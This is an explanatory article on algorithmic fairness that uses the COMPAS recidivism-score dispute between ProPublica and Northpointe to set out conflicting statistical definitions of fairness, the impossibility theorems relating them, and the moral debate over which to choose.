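# Fairness in algorithms: one agreed principle, incompatible technical definitions

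## What did ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer-generated scores and decisions treat people justly. Banks score loan applicants, employers rank job candidates, and courts estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. These scores may affect groups differently, such as women and men or Black and white people. Almost everyone agrees that scores should be fair, but checking a score for fairness requires choosing a measure, and the available measures often give opposite results.

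The best-known example is a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom, examined the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (later renamed equivant), the company that sold COMPAS, analysed the same data and concluded that the score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both based their arguments on fairness, and they agreed on most of the arithmetic.

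### The score and the data

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, began the dispute. It reported that the scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, among other things, but not race. Northpointe did not publish the formula that turns the answers into a score.

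The Broward sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 because its jail was crowded. Judges received the scores at pretrial hearings to help them identify defendants who were low-risk enough to release on bail. The county did not use the scores in sentencing. It is unclear how much the scores affected judges' decisions. The judge who handled most of the release hearings told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years, and they found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial. California's state prisons still use COMPAS to assess people's rehabilitation needs, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), but their primary predictor of risk is a different tool.

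ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes its method. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. It then matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records up to 1 April 2016. It counted a person as a recidivist if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The data therefore record rearrests, so they omit crimes that the police never discovered and include arrests of innocent people. After ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 remained.

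Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. ProPublica needed a single cut-off to count correct and incorrect predictions, so it merged Medium with High and treated everyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk. It justified this by citing Northpointe's statement, in its guide for practitioners, that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

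### Two readings of one table

These are ProPublica's counts for the two groups at issue. The remaining people in the data were mostly Hispanic or of other backgrounds.

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no rearrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants, rearrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants, no rearrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants, rearrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

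The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here rearrest within two years. It was 51% among Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% among white defendants (966 of 2,454).

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later rearrested. Among those who were not, it calculated the share who had a higher-risk label, which is the false positive rate (FPR). The FPR was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who were rearrested, it calculated the share who had a low-risk label, which is the false negative rate (FNR). The FNR was lower for Black defendants, at 28% (532 of 1,901), than for white defendants, at 48% (461 of 966).

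*Machine Bias* opened with a false positive, Brisha Borden, and a false negative, Vernon Prater. Borden, who is Black and was 18, received a high-risk score after trying to ride off on a child's bicycle, and faced no new charges in the next two years. Prater, who is white and had served five years for armed robbery, received a low-risk score after a shoplifting arrest and later stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics from a warehouse. A score has error rate balance, also called equalized odds, when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups. COMPAS scores in Broward County were far from meeting this definition.

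Northpointe looked at the share of people with a higher-risk label who were rearrested, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). The PPV was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Northpointe held that COMPAS had predictive parity, which means that the PPV is the same in each group.

The two values are four points apart, but the difference does not help ProPublica's case. Black defendants with a higher-risk label were slightly more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same label. Black defendants with a low-risk label were also rearrested more often than their white counterparts (35% versus 29%). On this reading, if the labels were off at all, they were a little too lenient towards Black defendants.

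ProPublica already knew this, having published the 63% and 59% figures in its own account of the method. The two sides were dividing the same counts by different totals. Among Black defendants, 805 were labeled higher-risk but not rearrested. They made up 45% of all Black defendants who were not rearrested and 37% of all Black defendants labeled higher-risk. For the 349 white defendants in the same position, the corresponding shares were 23% and 41%. Black defendants therefore look much worse treated than white defendants by the first calculation and slightly better treated by the second.

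### Why each side chose its total

Northpointe gave a practical reason for its position in a 37-page report in July 2016. An official who reads a score does not know whether the defendant will be arrested again, so a rate that applies only to people with no rearrest does not help the official. ProPublica's reply quoted Northpointe as saying that such figures are of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The official does know the label, and needs to know how far to trust it and whether to trust it equally for everyone. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. In equivant's short public statement, *Response to ProPublica*, the company's first complaint is that ProPublica used statistics that ignore the difference in base rates.

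ProPublica granted part of this, writing that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk group if Black defendants are as a group more likely to be arrested again. But the score is used by a judge to make decisions that may put the defendant in jail. A defendant who will not be arrested again cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled higher-risk, and in Broward that chance was about twice as high for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that the point of due process is to keep people from being falsely accused, and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

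The reply contained a second, weaker argument. COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, although only 51% were rearrested. It put 35% of white defendants in that group, although 39% were rearrested. ProPublica took this to mean that the software overestimated the danger from Black defendants and underestimated it from white defendants. But the comparison depends heavily on the cut-off. If only High scores count as higher risk, the higher-risk group is much smaller than the number of people rearrested, among both Black and white defendants.

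### The disputed row label

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed partly about wording. The table in *Machine Bias* had a row headed "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which gave 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for African American defendants. These were false positive rates, the share of defendants with no rearrest who had been labeled higher risk. Many readers will take the heading to mean the share of defendants labeled higher risk who did not reoffend, which was higher for white defendants (41%) than for African American defendants (37%). Northpointe accused ProPublica of presenting "model errors", its term for the false positive and false negative rates, as "target population errors", its term for the share of people with a given label for whom the label proved wrong.

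ProPublica answered "Not so" and said that it had reported the differences in true and false positive rates. That was correct about the numbers but did not explain the heading. ProPublica then made the mistake at issue. In its general reply of July 2016, it wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23% of white defendants with comparable scores. The correct figures for that sentence are 37% and 41%. A few lines earlier, it had described 1,488 white defendants as categorised as higher risk, but 1,488 is the number who were not rearrested, and only 854 were labelled higher risk.

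The technical reply contains a related error. ProPublica had calculated likelihood ratios, which divide the share of rearrested people who got the higher-risk label by the share of people not rearrested who got it. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with the label is more likely to be rearrested than a Black defendant with it. Its own table shows the opposite, with rearrest rates of 59% for white defendants with the label and 63% for Black defendants with it. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label raises the odds of rearrest, and white defendants had lower odds to begin with.

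Northpointe's complaint about the wording was fair. But the errors do not change the counts, so the false positive rates are still 45% and 23%.

### Objections to the statistics

Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, arguing that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by grouping Medium scores with High ones. Counting only High scores does lower the rates, to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the Black rate is then three times the white rate, up from about twice. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp repeated the comparison at both cut-offs, on a somewhat smaller sample, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants at the lower cut-off, and 14% and 5% at the higher one. They described this as a somewhat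 different pattern of results. The rates are lower at the higher cut-off, but the Black rate is well above the white rate at both.

Flores and his co-authors, two criminal justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administrative office, mainly disputed what counts as a test of bias. They took their standard from educational and psychological testing, where a test is unbiased if the same score predicts the same result whatever group a person belongs to. After accounting for age and gender, they found that Black defendants' odds of rearrest were 1.45 times those of white defendants. Adding the COMPAS score to the model reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant, and the link between score and rearrest was about equally strong for both groups. They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

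ProPublica had run its regression in the other direction. It used race, age, gender, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest to predict who would get a higher-risk label, and it reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get the label than otherwise similar white defendants. That figure follows from ProPublica's coefficients for one reference case and is not an average over all defendants. The case is a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later rearrest, whose chance of a higher-risk label is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. Northpointe called the model misspecified. Flores and colleagues found it odd to predict a score from an arrest that happened after the scoring. ProPublica replied that it had not been trying to predict arrests, only to find out whether race was related to the score after accounting for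 other differences.

The disagreement over the table recurs in the two regressions. Flores and his co-authors compared the rearrests of people with the same score, while ProPublica compared the scores of people with the same record of rearrest, so both results can be true.

In their rejoinder, Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, while Northpointe had developed them for people under supervision after their cases were decided. Broward County was also using the scales on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies to the county's use as well as to ProPublica's test.

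The most serious flaw in the data went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which people had received their scores. Since the criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had removed such people if they had no rearrest and kept them if they had one. The data therefore contained 998 people with a rearrest who did not belong there, and the two-year rearrest rate for the whole sample came out at 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. Northpointe and Flores's team had both worked from the same files and missed the error too. Barenstein recalculated the rates without the 998:

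| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction could not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no rearrest, because it removed none of them. The false negative rate barely moved, because the 998 people removed had much the same mix of labels as the others with a rearrest. ProPublica's central finding therefore holds despite its mistake. Northpointe's preferred measure, PPV, worsens more. In the corrected data, about half of white defendants with a higher-risk label had no rearrest, and the gap in PPV between the groups grows from four points to six. The correction also removes half of ProPublica's argument about over- and underestimation. About 32% of white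 defendants in the corrected data had a higher-risk label and 30% had a rearrest, so the software no longer appears to have underestimated their risk.

The base rates still differ by 13 percentage points after the correction. This difference soon led several researchers to prove that no adjustment of the score could have satisfied both sides.

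## Why can a risk score not satisfy both definitions?

Within months of the dispute, four teams of researchers independently concluded that no realistic score can have both predictive parity and error rate balance when two groups have different base rates. ProPublica reported their findings late in 2016. One of the researchers, the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, had started out looking for a way to produce fewer false positives without making the higher-risk label less reliable. The obstacle was arithmetic, and it applies to far more than COMPAS.

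### One equation for all the rates

The shortest proof comes from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Her paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that a single equation relates the base rate, the PPV and the two error rates.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains p × N people with a rearrest, and all of them have a higher-risk label except the share FNR. The number of correct higher-risk labels is therefore p × N × (1 − FNR). For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, because the PPV is the correct share of all higher-risk labels. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people with no rearrest gives the false positive rate:

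FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The derivation does not depend on how the score works. With the Broward counts for Black defendants, the three factors are 1,901/1,795, 805/1,369 and 1,369/1,901. Their product is 805/1,795, which is the 45% that ProPublica reported. For white defendants, the same calculation gives 349/1,488, or 23%.

Now suppose that someone repairs COMPAS so that both groups have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%. The base rates stay as they were. For 1,000 people from each group, the results are:

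| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 514 | 394 |
| Correct higher-risk labels (65% of those) | 334 | 256 |
| False positives (two for every three correct labels) | 223 | 171 |
| No rearrest | 486 | 606 |
| FPR | 46% | 28% |

The Black group has more false positives and fewer people who were not rearrested, so its false positive rate is higher. Whenever both groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of rearrest, p/(1 − p). That ratio is 1.6 in ProPublica's data and about 1.8 with the corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, so correcting the data makes the conflict slightly worse.

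When base rates differ, the equation allows a score to satisfy both definitions in only one useful case, a PPV of 100%. Nobody is then wrongly labelled higher-risk, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups. COMPAS has a PPV of only about 60%.

### The same conflict for probabilities

Chouldechova's equation concerns labels, which depend on a cut-off. One might hope to avoid the problem by dropping the cut-off and giving the judge a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that route. They set three conditions for a fair probability score:

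- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction z of the people given probability z have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

For probabilities, the two balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false negative and false positive rates. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly (Theorem 1.1).

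Calibration fixes the total of the scores in each group. If ten people in a group receive a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and calibration means that three of them have the outcome. The same is true of every other score, so a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. If 50 of 100 people in one group have the outcome and 25 of 100 in the other, the scores total 50 in the first group and 25 in the second.

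Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

50x + 50y = 50

75x + 25y = 25

The first equation gives x + y = 1 and the second gives 3x + y = 1. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the outcome then has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

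If both groups had 50 people with the outcome, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would satisfy them. The simplest solution gives everyone a score of 0.5, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. A fair score is therefore possible when base rates are equal, but it may not be a good one. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that any fair score loses accuracy unless the most accurate score is already fair. If everyone with the same recorded characteristics must get the same score, deciding whether any fair score is better than the useless one is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

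Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their proof that the predictor already makes the best possible use of its information, so that its scores reflect the exact share of people with each set of characteristics who have the outcome. A more capable AI model working from the same records can approach that limit but cannot pass it, so better modeling alone would not reach the exception for perfect prediction. That would take information that makes the outcome more predictable, and rearrest depends partly on what happens after the scoring, such as where the police patrol.

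Better prediction shrinks the problem. In the example above, suppose the score is calibrated and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. People without it then average 0.40 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.13 in the other. If prediction improves until people with the outcome average 0.9 in both groups, those figures fall to 0.10 and 0.03. The gap drops from 0.27 to 0.07, although one average is still three times the other.

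Replacing the algorithm with a judge does not help either. The theorem covers every way of assigning people to levels of risk, including a judge's intuition. It even covers a judge who never states a probability and only sorts defendants into two categories, since the share of people in each category who have the outcome can serve as its score. The theorem also applies outside criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates the chance of being a carrier must do at least one of three things: give skewed probabilities for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex higher average scores than non-carriers of the other, or give carriers of one sex higher average scores than carriers of the other.

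### Calibration is not predictive parity

Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing its predictive parity, and Flores's team defended it by citing something close to calibration. The two properties sound alike, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off.

Suppose that everyone above the cut-off has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9, and that both scores are accurate for both groups. In one group, half of the people above the cut-off have each score, so the PPV is 75%. In the other, four out of five have the lower score, so the PPV is 66%. The PPVs differ because the groups have different proportions of each score above the cut-off, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

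Something similar probably explains the four-point difference in PPV in Broward County. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that among people with a COMPAS score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants were rearrested. But the higher-risk label covers every score from 5 to 10, and Black defendants had more of the high scores.

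Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that using true probabilities would not solve this. Their method turns calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions that do have predictive parity, in a strict sense that also requires the outcome to be equally common across groups among people labelled low-risk. It uses group membership and decides some cases at random.

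Calibration is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more, in a place where Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. A malicious official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' prior arrests and scores them all at 20%. Every score is calibrated, but the court detains only the Black defendants who scored 40%.

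### What each compromise costs

The choice of which condition to give up depends on who bears the errors. Chouldechova calculated the effect of these errors under a simple sentencing rule, in which people with a low-risk label get the minimum sentence and people with a higher-risk label get the maximum. Among people with no rearrest, the average sentences of the two groups differ by the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, then at the Broward rates Black defendants with no rearrest would serve on average 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. Among people with a rearrest, the difference depends on the gap in false negative rates instead, and Black defendants would serve on average 2.4 months more.

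This is a thought experiment, but Chouldechova made it more realistic by applying sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward defendants. Black defendants received longer average sentences at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell. Criminal history explained only part of the difference in false positives. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk label, and 1.7 times the odds after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

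She listed three ways to adjust a score, each of which equalises two of the rates and lets the third differ. The table applies them to Black defendants, holding the rates for white defendants where they are:

| | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, actual | 59% | 23% | 48% |
| Black defendants, actual | 63% | 45% | 28% |
| Black defendants, PPV and FPR matched | 59% | 23% | 68% |
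| Black defendants, PPV and FNR matched | 59% | 38% | 48% |
| Black defendants, FPR and FNR matched | 70% | 23% | 48% |

Matching the PPV and the FPR has a serious drawback, because about 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested would have a low-risk label. Chouldechova thought that matching both error rates might be preferable, at least in some cases. One way is to use a different cut-off for each group. ProPublica reported that when she tried this on the Broward data, the PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. However, the table shows that the FNR for Black defendants also rose, from 28% to 48%.

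*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the same trade-off in the other direction, starting with a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common cut-off of 0.50, the PPVs are close (73% and 69%), but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings both of its error rates within two percentage points of the first group's, but its PPV then falls to about 54%, according to Chouldechova's equation.

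Separate cut-offs do not always achieve error rate balance, because a score may predict better for one group than for another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a general method. For each group, it plots the false positive rate at every possible cut-off against the share of people with the outcome who are correctly labelled. Error rate balance requires a point on this plot that every group can reach. If the groups' curves do not meet at a suitable point, the method uses two cut-offs within a group. People above both get the label, people below both do not, and a random draw decides for anyone in between. This lowers accuracy for the better-predicted group to the level available for the worst-predicted one.

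Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. A lender using one cut-off for everyone would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, while a lender satisfying error rate balance would earn 80.2%. A weaker rule, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would not default have the same chance of a loan whatever their race. A lender following it would earn 92.8%. Hardt and colleagues regard the lost profit as an advantage, since it moves the burden of uncertainty from the borrowers to the lender, who can pay for better predictions.

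In criminal justice, equalising error rates can also harm the public. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this harm using data on 3,377 Broward defendants, their own risk model, which did not use race, and rules that each detained 30% of defendants. They proved that such a rule must use the same cut-off for everyone to prevent as much violent crime as possible. A single cut-off would detain 32% of the Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, and 14% of the white defendants who would not. Equalising these false positive rates requires separate cut-offs for each group. They estimated that violent crime by released defendants would then rise by 7%, and that the single cut-off would have released 14% of the people detained.

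These estimates rely on arrests for violent crime, leave out the long-term effects of detention, and cover only one model in one county. But they show that either choice harms some people, and a single cut-off can also be defended as fair because it holds everyone to the same standard. Even if the groups had equal base rates, a single cut-off would usually still produce unequal false positive rates if risk were more spread out in one group than in the other.

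### How close can a score come?

All of this concerns exact equality, and few people would object to a gap of one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated the point with Theorem 1.2. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then one of two things must be true. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

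f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For an error of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in ProPublica's Broward data differ by more than that (0.12), so people who were rearrested would need an average score of at least 0.895. No one can predict rearrest that well. For an error of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, well above the difference in base rates. The theorem then does not rule out a suitable score, though it does not prove that one exists.

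Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that allowing small differences between groups leaves many ways to approximately satisfy both definitions. They counted the possible combinations of positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. When these measures had to match exactly across the groups, combinations existed only where the base rates were equal. When they could differ by up to five points, many combinations existed for base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes 20. The number of combinations was greatest when both base rates were near 50%.

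Chouldechova's equation supports them on ProPublica's original figures. If white defendants still have a PPV of 59%, an FPR of 23% and an FNR of 48%, Black defendants could have a PPV of 64%, an FPR of 28% and an FNR of 53%. Every gap is then about five points, including the FPR gap that ProPublica objected to, which was 21 points. But the FNR for Black defendants would nearly double, from 28% to 53%. With the corrected base rates, the same exercise narrowly fails, leaving an FPR gap of six or seven points.

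Bell and colleagues also looked at real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects. For each combination of a dataset, an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, they searched for a set of people to select that would keep all three measures within a small tolerance. They found such a set in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

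This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the search used the recorded outcomes, and a bank choosing among loan applicants does not know who will default. Bell and colleagues showed that acceptable selections exist, but they say that how to find a model that makes them is an open question. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites empirical work of this kind to argue that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as a reason to give up on narrowing the gaps, but it does not show that a usable score can narrow them all with acceptable trade-offs.

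Someone also has to choose the tolerance. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests letting predicted recidivism rates differ by up to 5% between racial groups, while *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests the COMPAS data against several tolerances. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the difference in PPV between Black defendants and everyone else counts as a violation, so COMPAS fails the test that Northpointe chose for it. With other tolerances, the result changes. Bell and colleagues recommend consulting the people affected and setting the tolerance beforehand, since anyone who sets it after seeing the results can choose whether the score passes.

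*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, a score can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, even when the base rates are equal. But almost any difference in averages counts as a violation in this theorem, including a difference in average age, which few people would call unfair in itself.

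## Why are there so many definitions, and is one of them right?

The impossibility results mean that anyone who builds or buys a score has to choose between definitions of fairness, but they don't show which one to prefer. In a 2018 conference tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued against his field's long-held hope of settling the choice by agreeing on a single correct definition.

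Narayanan wanted policymakers to see which values were at stake in disputes that sounded technical, and philosophers to connect the trade-offs with theories of justice. He told computer scientists that the spread of definitions is "to be celebrated, not shunned". People define fairness differently in mathematics because they disagree about what it requires, and they cannot settle that moral disagreement by calculation.

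### What the definitions cover

Going by *TL;DS*, a set of notes on the talk, the definitions fall into seven kinds:

| Kind | When a system counts as fair |
|---|---|
| Statistical bias | Its estimates are right on average |
| Group measures | A chosen rate, such as the PPV, is the same in each group |
| Blindness | It does not use group membership |
| Individual fairness | It treats similar people similarly |
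| Fair process | It uses only information that people think it fair to use |
| Diversity | The people or items it selects are varied enough |
| Representation | It does not stereotype or demean a group |

Inconsistent naming makes it look as if there are more definitions than there are. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology", and error rate balance has at least three names. But the seven kinds do differ. The last one, for example, covers image searches that show mostly men for some occupations. Such a search doesn't grant or refuse anyone anything, so it has no false positive rate to compare.

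Statistical bias is the narrowest test. Narayanan said that COMPAS passes it as a predictor of rearrest, though not necessarily of reoffending. The test doesn't measure which people the errors affect. A score that gave every defendant the average risk would pass, although it would be too high for some and too low for others.

Blindness is the easiest definition to explain to the public, and COMPAS meets it for race. But other facts, such as a person's neighbourhood, can reveal race, and machine learning is good at finding such stand-ins. Blindness can also make a score less fair, for example by ignoring sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that fewer than 50% of Broward women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who trusted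 the score would have detained some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter to the decision. Someone must first decide which ways matter and how to measure similarity. Dwork's team wanted that measure to be public and open to debate, but Narayanan observed that companies have more reason to keep it secret. Cut-offs also conflict with individual fairness, because a defendant who scores 4 on COMPAS may be almost identical to one who scores 5, yet only the second gets a higher-risk label. Avoiding such jumps requires assigning labels partly at random, with the chance of a higher-risk label rising gradually with the score, and many defendants would object to that too.

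### Whose interest does each measure serve?

Narayanan explained the COMPAS dispute by matching each fairness measure to the party whose interest it reflects. He matched the PPV to the judge and the false positive rate to the defendant, much as Northpointe and ProPublica had done. He then added society, which may want the people selected to be demographically balanced. That interest corresponds to demographic parity, which requires the system to select or label the same share of each group. Of these three measures, only the PPV was close to equal across groups in COMPAS.

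The pairing helps explain why neither side persuaded the other, but it is too simple to guide a choice. Future victims of crime have an interest in the false negative rate, and a defendant jailed because of a label has an interest in how reliable that label is. The parties also have unequal influence over which measure is adopted. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare.

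### Why do the base rates differ?

The choice of definition also depends on why one group has a higher base rate than another. Narayanan gave three possible reasons: biased measurement, past injustice, and real differences between the groups.

The first problem is biased measurement. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 30 of the 40 in one group and 20 of the 40 in the other. An accurate predictor of rearrest will rate the first group as riskier. It will look perfectly calibrated, because anyone checking it will use the same arrest records. In this case, demographic parity would bring the predictor's labels closer to the truth, since the groups reoffend equally often.

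Past injustice is a harder case, because if poverty and unemployment have led one group to reoffend more, a score that reflects this is accurate and equalising the labels no longer corrects an error. Narayanan compared equalising them to affirmative action. People who think the courts should not add to a disadvantage that society created may still favour it, while those who care only about present risk will prefer a calibrated score and a single cut-off.

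If the groups differ for reasons unrelated to injustice, the case for demographic parity is weak. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that even a perfectly accurate predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

The data alone rarely show how much each cause contributes. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why by separating what a decision-maker wants to know from what the records contain. A college may want to know an applicant's ability, but it sees only grades and test scores. Since nobody can observe ability directly, the college has to make an assumption, and Friedler and colleagues describe two:

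- "What you see is what you get": the records reflect the real quality closely enough to compare people. Treating people with similar records similarly is then fair to individuals.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, so large differences in the records come from how society produced or measured them. Giving the groups similar results then avoids discrimination.

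The second assumption can also be a moral position. A college may accept that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared and still decide not to count that against them.

Each assumption can do harm when it is false. If the records are biased, individual fairness passes that bias on to the decisions. If one group is better at the task, requiring equal results discriminates against that group. The assumptions may both be false at once, because two groups can differ somewhat while biased records exaggerate the difference, and in that case neither individual fairness nor equal results is quite right.

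Members of the public also seem to care about causes. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. Participants preferred a joint system that was equally accurate for both groups when they were told that models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or were told nothing about such models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a joint system as fairer if it kept that difference. The participants came largely from one university and data science groups, so the result may not hold for patients or defendants.

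*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how researchers on educational testing had the same argument half a century earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for members of a group, which is close to the standard that Flores's team later applied to COMPAS. Robert Thorndike proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. ProPublica's weaker argument, that COMPAS overestimated the danger from Black defendants and underestimated it from white ones, relied on the same ratio. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that the two standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or group membership is unrelated to success. By 1976 researchers had also defined fairness as equal PPVs and as equal error rates. The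 work then largely stopped, partly because researchers had concluded that choosing a definition depended on values that statistics could not supply.

### The case for a single cut-off

Not everyone welcomed the variety of definitions. In the same year as Narayanan's tutorial, another at the machine learning conference ICML, *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, warned that nearly all the prominent definitions have flaws that can cause serious harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel developed that argument in their paper, where they propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cut-off to everyone.

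They mainly criticize the comparison of error rates. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 30 people in each would commit a violent crime if released. In the first group, half the people have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%. In the second, half have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%. A judge who knows these risks and detains everyone above 30% will detain 50 people from each group. In the first group, the judge detains 30 of the 70 people who would not commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second, the judge detains 25 of the 70, or 36%. The error rates differ even though the judge applied the same standard to accurate information and the groups have equal base rates.

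Discrimination shows up at the margin, where a judge might detain a Black defendant but release a white defendant with the same risk. A group's false positive rate also depends on how many of its members are far from the margin, whose cases any judge would decide the same way. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

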